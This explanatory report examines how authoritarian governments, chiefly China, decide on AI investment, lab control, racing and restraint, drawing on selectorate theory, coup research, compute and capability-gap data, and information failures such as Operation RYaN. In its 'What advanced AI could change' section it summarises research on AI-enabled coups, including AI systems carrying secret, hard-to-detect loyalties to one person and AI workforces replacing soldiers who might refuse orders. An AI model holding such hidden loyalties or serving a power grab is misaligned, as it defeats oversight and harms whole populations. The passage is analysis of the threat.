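# How authoritarian governments make decisions, and what they might do as artificial general intelligence approaches

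## What is an authoritarian system, and which AI decisions would its leaders face?

An authoritarian government is one whose leaders run little risk of losing office in a free election and answer to no independent court or parliament. Such governments rule a large share of the world's population, and one of them, China, has the only AI industry that comes close to the American one. If AI systems keep improving until they can do most intellectual work, a small number of people in Beijing and a few other capitals will have to decide how much to spend on them, who should own them, and what to do about rivals. Political scientists have long studied how such leaders decide on wars, weapons and economic policy. Little of that work concerns AI, so applying it to AI means reasoning from older cases.

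*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) starts from the common definition of authoritarianism as a political system that limits pluralism, competition or the accountability of the executive. The emphasis on limited pluralism goes back to Juan Linz's 1964 study of Spain under Franco. An authoritarian state can still have elections, courts and parliaments, and most have all three. Some scholars argue that rulers treat these institutions as obstacles and gradually weaken them, while others argue that rulers keep them because they help to manage the elite and make the regime look lawful. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for oversight without real enforcement. The concept is useful in AI policy because a safety law in such a state could bind companies tightly while barely constraining the leader.

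The same paper also applies the word "authoritarian" to practices found in democracies too, such as intrusive surveillance. But the regime is what matters for questions about who decides and who can object.

### Four types of regime

Authoritarian regimes differ a good deal in who can say no to the leader. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) sorts the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 by the group that controls appointments, policy and the security forces. Four of these types matter most.

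- In a dominant-party regime, a party organisation controls access to high office and the leader has to work through it. Vietnam, under its Communist Party, is a current example.
- In a military regime, a group of officers chooses the leader and keeps a say over policy. Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, is probably the nearest case today.
- In a monarchy, a ruling family holds the main posts and settles the succession, as in Saudi Arabia.
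- In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments and policy, and no party, army or family can check that person. Russia under Vladimir Putin is the usual example.

The data stop in 2010, so placing today's governments takes judgement, and a specialist could quarrel with any of these examples.

In this scheme, a regime can outlast its leader. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, replaced him, and the same group went on ruling by much the same rules. At other times the whole group loses power. Geddes and colleagues found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another. Autocrats therefore have to consider that they could lose power to rivals at home who would be no more democratic, as well as to a popular uprising.

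Regimes can also combine these types, and QoG, a Swedish institute that distributes the data, lists labels such as "Military-Personal" and "Party-Military". The full scheme also includes oligarchies and armies that rule from behind a civilian front. *Classifying Non-Democracies*, a conference paper on the rival schemes, describes one by Cheibub and colleagues that recognises only military, monarchic and civilian regimes, with no personalist type. There is good reason to be wary of the personalist type, because how far one person dominates is a matter of degree and can rise or fall within any party, army or royal house. Geddes, Wright and Frantz partly addressed this in their later data, described on the *Autocratic Regime Data Set* project page, which include a measure of personalism that changes over time within a regime.

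This matters most in China. The Communist Party has governed since 1949, and its organisation reaches into every ministry and most large firms. By that test China is a dominant-party regime. But Xi Jinping had the limit on presidential terms removed in 2018 and took a third term as party leader in 2022, breaking with the pattern his predecessors had set. China is best described as having a strong party with growing personalist rule. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest regular decision-making body, can still restrain Xi.

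### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for when it has arrived, and the term's meaning and importance vary from place to place. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference held in Shanghai that July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Chinese official texts are also hard to translate on this point, because their term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI.

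Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. It matters for strategy because a small lead could grow, as whoever has the better AI systems gets the next improvement sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, raises a mild version of this worry in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, suggesting that the American lead may be widening because American firms already use AI to speed up work on their next models.

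A frontier laboratory is an organisation that trains AI models among the most capable in the world, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Compute is the chips, and time on them, that a laboratory needs to train a model and run it for users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone with the hardware can run or modify it. The developer can't recall these copies once people have downloaded them. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the parameters private and sells access through its own service.

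### Five choices

As AI approached AGI, a leader in Beijing, Moscow or Riyadh would face at least five choices. The most ordinary is how much to invest in AI. Chips, electricity, engineers and money used for AI can't also be used for the army, pensions or other industries, and nobody knows the return in advance.

Leaders would also have to decide who runs the laboratories. A government can nationalise a laboratory by taking ownership or full operational control. It can also leave the firm in private hands and direct it through licences, finance, procurement, access to compute and party channels, which is best described as state steering.

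If a rival seemed close to AGI, the leader would have to choose between racing to catch up, trying to delay the rival by sabotage, and accepting second place. The leader would also have to decide whether to slow AI development. A leader might want to slow down for fear of losing control, meaning that AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop, or because rapid change could unsettle the regime.

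The last decision is whether to make an agreement with rivals and whether to keep it. Leaders face a commitment problem, in which both sides might gain from a deal but at least one cannot credibly promise to honour it.

There is much more evidence on some of these choices than on others. Governments have been making recorded decisions about AI spending and AI companies for years. But no government has yet had to respond to a rival close to AGI, and no treaty caps AI development, so claims about racing, sabotage and restraint are based on theory, older technologies and interpretations of official statements.

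### Where Chinese laboratories stood in late 2026

How urgent each choice is depends on how far ahead or behind a state is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has applied this reasoning to democracies, arguing that if they slow down by more than their lead, projects under the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. Qian quotes that argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

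Most of the discussion concerns China because no other authoritarian state is near the frontier of AI. Russia has no laboratory of comparable standing, and the Gulf monarchies mainly invest and host data centres. Poe Zhao, an analyst quoted in Hürriyet Daily News (2026) during the Shanghai conference, called China the "closest and most comprehensive competitor" of the United States but said the Americans had a clear lead in advanced chips. The Chinese developers that come up repeatedly, with their models in parentheses, are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM), and Alibaba (Qwen).

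People often treat two measurements from mid-2026 as estimates of how far Chinese AI lags. In May, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared open-weight and closed models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 index points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

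The other measurement, from July, covers only the skills needed for cyber-attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. On longer exercises, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing. By October, however, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's own cyber index, according to its *Open-weight models*.

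Neither measurement captures the whole gap between China and the United States. Both compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only roughly matches a comparison of Chinese models with American ones, because American firms also publish open-weight models and some Chinese models are closed. The distinction made little difference in Epoch's May data, where Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, slightly below Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. It would matter a great deal if Chinese laboratories began to keep their best work private. AISI also warns against inferring other abilities from cyber skills. Both comparisons exclude models that a laboratory has built but not released.

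Direct comparisons between the two countries show a somewhat larger lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

The measured gap between DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI is not a neutral party, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. CFR notes that DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of three to six months. *How far behind are open models?*, an essay on the forum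 LessWrong, also concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose copies can perform worse than the original.

Some evidence, however, suggests that the American lead is small. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a popular leaderboard, and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead might have collapsed. A joint British and American test, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), then found that the model performed significantly worse than the newest frontier systems on cyber tasks. In October a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the Chinese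 lag at just 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure rests on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. A two-point difference is weak evidence of how many months of work separate the laboratories, and only three of the top 15 models there were Chinese.

By the end of November, the gap had changed again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that on another composite index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that lowered Chinese scores slightly. Such swings are to be expected, because a lag measured in months shrinks when a strong Chinese model appears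 and grows with each American release. Six to eight months seems a fair estimate of the lag for publicly released models in late 2026. The nine months that Tom's Hardware mentions is a guess about what happens if American restrictions have a stronger effect.

### The compute shortage

Chips are the main constraint on Chinese laboratories. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and produces about 50 times as much. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and since December 2024 they have also covered the fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, could fit Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. Engineers whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai put Huawei's processors about two generations behind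 the leading international ones. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting as many as 8,192 of its processors in one system. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that power cannot replace the advanced chips and memory China lacks.

Chinese firms therefore rely on American hardware. They buy some chips legally, smuggle others, and rent still more in foreign data centres, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Renting became harder in the autumn, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases because it lacks advanced chips. Graylin, writing in the summer before the rules changed, judged that the shortage was being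 managed and was not a crisis.

80,000 Hours cites an estimate that, based on compute alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind, roughly twice the lag that evaluators measure. Much of the difference may come from distillation, in which a laboratory puts huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to it. If the institute's estimate is right, China's position depends on American chips and the output of American models, both of which Americans can restrict.

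The Chinese government caused part of the shortage itself. In January 2026 the US government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying it to protect the domestic chip industry.

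## What do authoritarian leaders want, and what do models of political survival predict?

Political scientists who model authoritarian rule usually assume that leaders want, above all, to stay in power. A leader may also care about national greatness, an ideology or a family fortune, but losing office usually ends their ability to pursue these goals. The assumption is also practical, because outsiders can try to work out whose support Xi Jinping needs even though they can't know what he privately wants.

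### Selectorate theory

The best-known model of this kind, selectorate theory, has two central terms. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate (S) as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition (W) as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to remain in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is often close to half of it. In a monarchy such as Saudi Arabia, the selectorate may be no larger than the royal family. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2005; first published in 2003) presents the full theory, with formal proofs and statistics from many countries.

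A leader can reward chosen supporters with private goods, such as cash or a monopoly. Public goods, such as clean water or national defence, reach everyone. Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend, and that spending it on clinics would be worth $500 to each citizen. If the winning coalition has 1,000 members, the leader could instead give each of them $1 million, which they would much prefer. If the coalition has 10 million members, each would get only $100, so they would prefer the clinics. The two options are worth the same to members when the coalition has 2 million people. Two equally greedy leaders could therefore spend the money differently because their coalitions differ in size.

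The theory predicts that a leader can pay less for loyalty when W/S is small. A supporter who helps a challenger into office may not get a place in the new coalition, and in the simplest version of the theory the chance of getting one is W/S. Suppose the coalition of 1,000 is drawn from a selectorate of 1 million, perhaps the members of a ruling party. A defector has a one in 1,000 chance of receiving $1 million from the next leader, so defecting is worth $1,000 on average. The present leader has to pay each supporter only slightly more than that, about $1 million in all, and can keep the other $999 million. If the selectorate is instead a royal family of 2,000, the chance is one in two, defecting is worth $500,000 on average, and the leader has to spend about half the budget to keep supporters loyal.

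Leaders are therefore safest with a small coalition and a large selectorate. Stalin had this advantage over the tsars, who had to fill senior posts with aristocrats. He could promote almost anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family, and his subordinates knew how easily he could replace them.

In the published model, as *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (Gallagher and Hanson, 2013) describes it, the leader also chooses a tax rate and citizens decide how much to work. The leader gives supporters just enough to match the best challenger's offer and keeps what is left. Applied to AI, the theory implies that a leader with a small coalition would prefer projects whose benefits can go to particular people, such as data-centre contracts or stakes in a laboratory, over cheap medical advice for the whole population.

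### Problems with the theory

China doesn't fit this theory well. Gallagher and Hanson point out that the theory implies every Communist regime should look like North Korea, where a narrow elite represses the population and does little for its welfare. China and Vietnam repressed opposition too, but they also grew fast and greatly reduced poverty.

Gallagher and Hanson trace the error to two assumptions. The model puts schools, roads, free speech and a free press in one bundle of public goods, so a leader who provides more of one must provide more of the others. China's leaders have built schools and roads without allowing a free press. The model also assumes that everyone in the selectorate has the same preferences, so only the size of the coalition matters. But a thousand industrialists would press for different policies than a thousand generals would. The Chinese Communist Party brought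 in private entrepreneurs, who had good reason to want growth.

Two of the theory's creators, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, addressed part of this problem in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* by adding the threat of revolution, which the original model had left out. In the revised model, a leader can respond to this threat by suppressing free assembly and information, or by placating people with more public goods. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Gallagher and Hanson reply that the revised model still treats public goods as one bundle, so it rules out China's combination of repression and growth. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later estimated each leader's risk of revolution and of a coup. They argue that leaders liberalise when the population is the greater threat,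 and concentrate power when the elite is.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it first seemed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had reported that countries with larger winning coalitions spend more on health and education, and that their people live longer and their economies grow faster. But most of those countries are democracies, so some other feature of democracy might explain these results. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a mistake in how the original analysis dealt with this. It controlled for only the part of each country's democracy score that the sizes of the coalition and selectorate could not explain, rather than the whole score. It therefore attributed to coalition size anything that coalition size and democracy could both explain.

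When Clarke and Stone put the full democracy score back into the analysis, 28 of 70 published results lost statistical significance and another five changed sign. The book had estimated that people in countries with the largest coalitions live nearly 13.5 years longer than those in countries with the smallest, more than four times the corrected figure. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors conceded the error and ran new tests, which they said supported the theory. Gallagher and Hanson remained sceptical.

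It is also hard to say who belongs to S and W in a country like China. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a later article, the same pair doubt that the terms mean much where no formal rules decide who takes over, and call the theory a blunt instrument. The Communist Party has about 100 million members, but only the 200 or so full members of its Central Committee formally elect the top leadership. If Xi needed, say, 50 people to stay in power, W/S would be a quarter if the selectorate is the Central Committee and practically zero if it is the whole party. His allies would have a fair chance of surviving his fall in the first case and almost none in the second. The theory therefore gives opposite answers about their loyalty depending on which selectorate the analyst chooses.

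The idea that leaders must satisfy the people who could remove them still holds despite these criticisms. But the size of the coalition predicts policy poorly unless we also know something about who is in it.

### Threats from allies and from the population

Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) focuses more on conflict between leaders and their allies. He argues that dictators face two problems. They must control the population, which they do through repression and by buying support, and they must share power with the allies they need in order to govern, such as generals and party bosses. No independent court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and either side may turn to violence.

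To see which problem is more dangerous, Svolik collected the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. He could establish what happened to 303 of them:

- Regime insiders removed 205.
- Popular uprisings removed 32.
- Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.
- Assassins killed 20.
- Foreign intervention removed 16.

Insiders account for 205 of the removals Svolik counts, or 68%. He calls all 205 coups, including those that civilians carried out, such as Leonid Brezhnev's removal of Khrushchev in 1964.

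Svolik's two-thirds figure applies only to dictators whom somebody forced out. It excludes those who died naturally, lost an election or handed over to an heir, so the people who sometimes cite it as the share of all dictators brought down by insiders are wrong. The public may also be more dangerous to dictators than the figure suggests, because uprisings may be rare only because dictators put so much effort into preventing them. Insiders and the public can also both play a part in a dictator's fall. In Romania in 1989, a crowd of about 100,000 turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu, but he fell after the army refused to go on using force against the protesters.

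Svolik explains how one person comes to dominate an authoritarian government. A leader often starts as the first among equals and tries to take a little more power. The allies' only real deterrent is the threat of rebellion, and because a rebellion might fail, they may let a small grab pass. After several successful grabs, they are too weak to stop the next one. Svolik calls the earlier stage contested autocracy and the later one established autocracy. The inner circle seldom overthrows an established autocrat. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Stalin died of a stroke.

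Regular meetings, term limits and retirement ages can slow this process by making a power grab easy to see, but only if the leader's allies are still able to punish it. Svolik argues that this is why collective leadership in China worked under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but failed to restrain Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping.

Six years after Svolik's book appeared, Xi had the presidential term limit removed. Svolik's theory can explain this, since it holds that rules fail without a credible threat behind them. But nobody outside the leadership can measure that threat until someone tests it, so the theory explains such events better than it forecasts them. A reviewer for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, found the analysis in selectorate theory persuasive, but similarly thought some of its historical cases looked like explanations made after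 the fact.

### Does the Chinese party put power before results?

Both models treat power mainly as something leaders must keep in order to enjoy its benefits. Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese elite politics at the University of California San Diego, went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, arguing that the Chinese party will protect its power even when it could safely give some up. Asked about zero-COVID, China's policy of suppressing every outbreak, he said the party will reject policies that weaken its control over the banks or make scientists more independent, and will accept deaths or a few years of slower growth as a result.

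China's economic boom suggests that this is not always true. By Shih's own account, local governments raised and spent much of their own revenue from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s. They competed for investment with tax breaks, and private firms drove growth. The party gave up a great deal of economic control and became far richer as a result. When it later admitted entrepreneurs, it also brought in people who did not owe their wealth to a party career.

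But the party later took back much of that control. In 1994 the central government took over the most lucrative tax, the value-added tax, because it feared that China might break apart as the Soviet Union had. After 2000, local governments regained some freedom by selling land, until Beijing ended the land boom in 2022. Even at its most relaxed, the party kept control of the army and senior appointments.

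Shih's claim is too strong as a general rule, though it may well describe the party under Xi. The longer record suggests that the party will give up control when it badly needs growth and expects it can take control back. Private AI laboratories could fit that pattern, because the government can withdraw a licence or cut off compute. Open-weight models fit it less well, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

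Shih thinks the party has prepared for this. He told Patel that its leaders fear someone, possibly inside the party, will use AI to usurp its power. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek has a person or team able to shut its systems down, because every major Chinese internet company has one. He offered no direct evidence about DeepSeek.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A leader may have to accept a greater risk of losing power to increase the rewards of office. Suppose a leader scores each option by multiplying the chance of staying in power by the value of being in power. To use made-up numbers, office is worth 100 with no AI project. A fast project, in which a laboratory works largely independently, would raise that value to 120 by making the country richer and stronger, but it would also create people and systems that the leader can't easily check. A slower project under close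 control would raise the value to 110 and be less dangerous to the leader at home.

| Option | No rival ahead | Rival ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No project | 0.90 × 100 = 90 | 0.75 × 100 = 75 |
| Fast, independent project | 0.72 × 120 = 86.4 | 0.72 × 120 = 86.4 |
| Slower, controlled project | 0.88 × 110 = 96.8 | 0.76 × 110 = 83.6 |

The controlled project is clearly the leader's best option unless a rival is ahead. In that case the fast project becomes the best option, because having no project or a slow one is now less safe for the leader. A stronger foreign power could coerce the country or embarrass its government.

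With a rival ahead, the leader chooses the fast project because its larger prize makes up for the extra risk. The controlled project still offers a better chance of survival, at 0.76 against 0.72. A leader who cared only about staying in office would not choose the fast project, whether or not a rival was ahead.

The switch also depends on the assumption that a rival's lead does no harm to a leader who has a fast project. If it cut that leader's chance of survival even slightly, from 0.72 to 0.69, the fast project's score would fall to 82.8 and the controlled project would again score higher. Shih's view of the party also favors the controlled project. If leaders value control for its own sake, an independent laboratory makes office less attractive to them, and lowering the value of office from 120 to 115 is enough to reverse the result.

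The calculation also counts losing power as zero, although deposed dictators often face prison or death. If losing power counts as minus 100 instead, the fast project scores 58.4 and the controlled one 59.6 when a rival is ahead. So a leader who expects to die in a coup should be more cautious about a fast project than one who expects a comfortable exile.

### What advanced AI could change

Whether a fast project would endanger the leader depends on who commands the AI. In Forethought's 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber-attack. They think the people most likely to seize power with such systems are the heads of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They warn that an AI workforce could be loyal only to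 the head of an institution, that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and that a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar observe that even dictators now depend on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. If AI did that work, a ruler could stay in power with a smaller winning coalition. In the earlier example, cutting the coalition from 1,000 people to 100 would reduce the total cost of its loyalty from about $1 million to $100,000. The population would also lose some protection, because an army of machines loyal to Ceaușescu would not have refused his orders as his soldiers did.

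The ruler might also need the public less as taxpayers. A government that lives off its citizens' work loses revenue if it represses them so harshly that the economy suffers. If AI systems did most of the work, repression would reduce revenue less. This extends Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's point about revenue to a case they did not study. AI's effects today are more modest. Sania and colleagues describe how it has cut the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, which makes the population easier to control, but leaders still need allies.

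A smaller coalition would not necessarily be safer for the leader. Supporters are interchangeable in the simple arithmetic, but the hundred who remained would include the engineers and security officials with access to the AI. A few of them might be able to remove the leader, and they could demand far more than $1,000 each for their loyalty.

Rulers have long faced what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma: an army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to overthrow its government. On the usual view, the more a leader builds up the army against foreign enemies, the greater the danger of a coup. According to Svolik, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, the Tunisian president who had ousted his own predecessor in 1987, kept his army small and underequipped for this reason.

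McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue instead that a severe foreign threat makes the army more loyal. Officers who overthrow the government must then defeat the foreign enemy themselves, so the stronger the enemy, the less they gain from a coup. Restraints on the army matter most when the threat is moderate.

If the same logic held for AI, the head of a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to seize power just as an American rival pulled ahead. But McMahon and Slantchev's argument depends on the foreign enemy still being hard to fight after a coup. That is true for a general, whose army is no better than before, but someone whose AI systems could defeat the government might expect them to deal with the foreign rival as well.

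Guardians can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. Skilled AI engineers would be in a similar position, since any new government would want to employ them.

China's leaders have kept control of the army fairly well so far, and the party's origins may have helped. Meng and Paine find in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion tend to last, because leaders and commanders who fought together can trust each other's promises to share power. The Chinese Communist Party came to power through a civil war, but its leaders have no such shared history with the founders of AI companies, most of whom made their careers in private business or research. Instead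 of relying on trust, the party's leaders could divide control of the most powerful AI systems among several agencies that watch one another, as many rulers have done with their security services. That would make a coup harder but also slow work on the systems.

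## What do leaders know, and when do they learn it?

A leader choosing between a fast AI project and a slow one needs to know how each is going. In an authoritarian state, the people who know this best are officials and managers whose careers depend on the leader, and they often have reason to withhold bad news.

### Fear and loyalty

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the basic problem in 1998 and called it the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him. A ruler who grows more powerful therefore knows less about what his subjects think, and has more reason to feel insecure.

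*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses Ceaușescu as its example. In 1968 tens of thousands of Romanians cheered him in Bucharest's Palace Square when he denounced the invasion of Czechoslovakia. He seems to have expected the same reception in December 1989, but the crowd began to jeer. Video of the speech shows his shock, and he was dead within four days.

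Another economist, Timur Kuran, uses the term "preference falsification" for when people publicly express views they don't hold because they fear the consequences of saying what they think. This misleads other citizens as well as the ruler. Someone who hates the government but sees the neighbours cheering may conclude that nobody else feels the same, so a regime can look solid until shortly before it falls.

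Wintrobe's conclusion doesn't always follow, though, because repression also makes an uprising easier to crush. In Gehlbach and colleagues' model, a very repressive ruler ignores the cheering and sends out the security forces anyway, since he loses little by using them. A mildly repressive ruler can mostly believe what he hears. A ruler in between may gamble that the support is real, as Ceaușescu did.

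Fear also affects whom a leader appoints. Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, model a leader who must choose between competent and loyal advisers. As Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) explains the model, a competent adviser can tell which challenger is likely to win and may change sides in time. A leader who has jailed or killed his rivals can expect the same treatment if he falls, so he prefers loyal but less competent advisers. Their bad advice creates new problems, which make him more fearful and more repressive. Egorov thinks China avoided this spiral by changing its leader about once a decade and that Xi may now be entering it, but this is an untested prediction from the model.

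### How much a good report is worth

Suppose a leader thinks an AI project has a 50% chance of being on track, and managers report every on-track project as on track but also say the same of 80% of failing projects. Out of 100 such projects, the leader would get 50 true good reports and 40 false ones. A good report would raise the leader's confidence only to 50/90, or 56%. If managers hid only 10% of failures, there would be five false reports, and confidence would rise to 50/55, or 91%.

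In general, after a report that a project is on track, the leader's confidence that it really is should be p / (p + (1 − p)q), where p is the leader's confidence before the report and q is the share of failing projects that managers report as on track. Gehlbach and colleagues use the same formula for a ruler trying to judge his own popularity.

If managers hide 80% of failures, a leader who knows this can allow for it, but one who believes they hide only 10% will be 91% confident when 56% would be right.

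This can happen even if each official lies only occasionally. If reports of bad news must pass through seven levels of a bureaucracy, and officials at each level pass them on 80% of the time, only 21% reach the top.

### Operation RYaN

In May 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the United States was "actively preparing for nuclear war". They announced Operation RYaN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack, to look for evidence of these preparations. KGB annual reports confirm that the operation existed, according to Unredacted (2014), a blog about declassified documents. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, citing the text of Andropov's speech, reports that he made the KGB's main objective not to miss preparations for a strike.

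Jones writes in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that Moscow required its officers abroad to send in alarming information. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, described the result as a "vicious circle". Moscow asked for signs of war, its officers supplied them, and their reports seemed to confirm that Moscow had been right to ask. Gordievsky said that most of his colleagues in London didn't believe an attack was coming, but that they had little to gain by saying so.

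The same formula applies here, where the reporting was biased towards alarm. Suppose Soviet leaders put the chance of an attack at 1%. If the KGB would send alarming reports 80% of the time even when no attack was coming, such a report should raise the figure to only about 1.2%. A leader who thought that rate was only 10% would raise the figure to about 9%.

*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study published by the CIA, describes a major war scare in the Soviet Union by 1983. Soviet forces raised their alert level that November during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, and lowered it when the exercise ended. Part of the correction came from abroad. Gordievsky told the British about the Soviet fears in early 1984, and President Reagan, after weighing the American intelligence, concluded that "maybe they are scared of us". He wanted to discuss it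 with Soviet leaders in person, according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington. But KGB officers were still filing RYaN reports in the later 1980s, so nobody seems to have fixed the reporting system.

Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders really were. Some critics call research on the war scare an "echo chamber" that relies on very little evidence. Soviet leaders also wanted to stop the United States from deploying new missiles in Western Europe, and appearing afraid could help. The National Security Archive concludes that the fear and the propaganda were both real. RYaN is good evidence that a leader's stated fears shape what subordinates report, but weaker evidence that those reports convinced the leaders.

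### The invasion of Ukraine

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its security service, the FSB, commissioned surveys of Ukrainian opinion. Two researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, saw the documents. Their report, *Ukraine Through Russia's Eyes*, says that 40% of respondents said they would not defend the country and only 27% trusted the presidency. The researchers thought the figures might well be accurate, but that peacetime opinions revealed little about how people would react to an invasion.

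The FSB's weakness lay more in how its officers reported on their own work. Russian spies had told their superiors that a network of agents in Ukraine would actively support an invasion. RUSI's *Russia’s spy operations have a major weakness* (2023) quotes a later study that found a systemic habit of exaggerating successes and hiding weaknesses from superiors.

Some of the error had nothing to do with dictatorship. In the first days of the war, the RUSI researchers themselves wrote that Russia could defeat Ukraine's armed forces. In the survey, 51% of Ukrainians thought their army could repel an invasion. This worried the researchers because professional analysts disagreed, but the 51% turned out to be closer to the truth.

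Putin also avoided people who might have objected. Andrey Kortunov, who sat on a panel that advised the Kremlin on foreign policy, said Putin had sidelined him and his colleagues and that the invasion shocked him, according to The Intercept (2022). The head of Russia's foreign intelligence service did ask for a delay to give his agency more time to prepare, but Putin refused, according to the BBC's *Russian spies more effective than army, say experts*.

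Better information might not have changed Putin's decision to invade Ukraine. Sonin (2024) argues in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War* that people had predicted the war's costs well. Analysts who understood those costs expected Putin not to invade, because they assumed he would weigh them as they did. Sonin blames imperial ideology combined with a personalist system that could not properly scrutinize the decision. The case therefore supports the model he built with Egorov, in which better-informed subordinates can't stop a bad decision, more clearly than it supports the explanation that nobody warned Putin.

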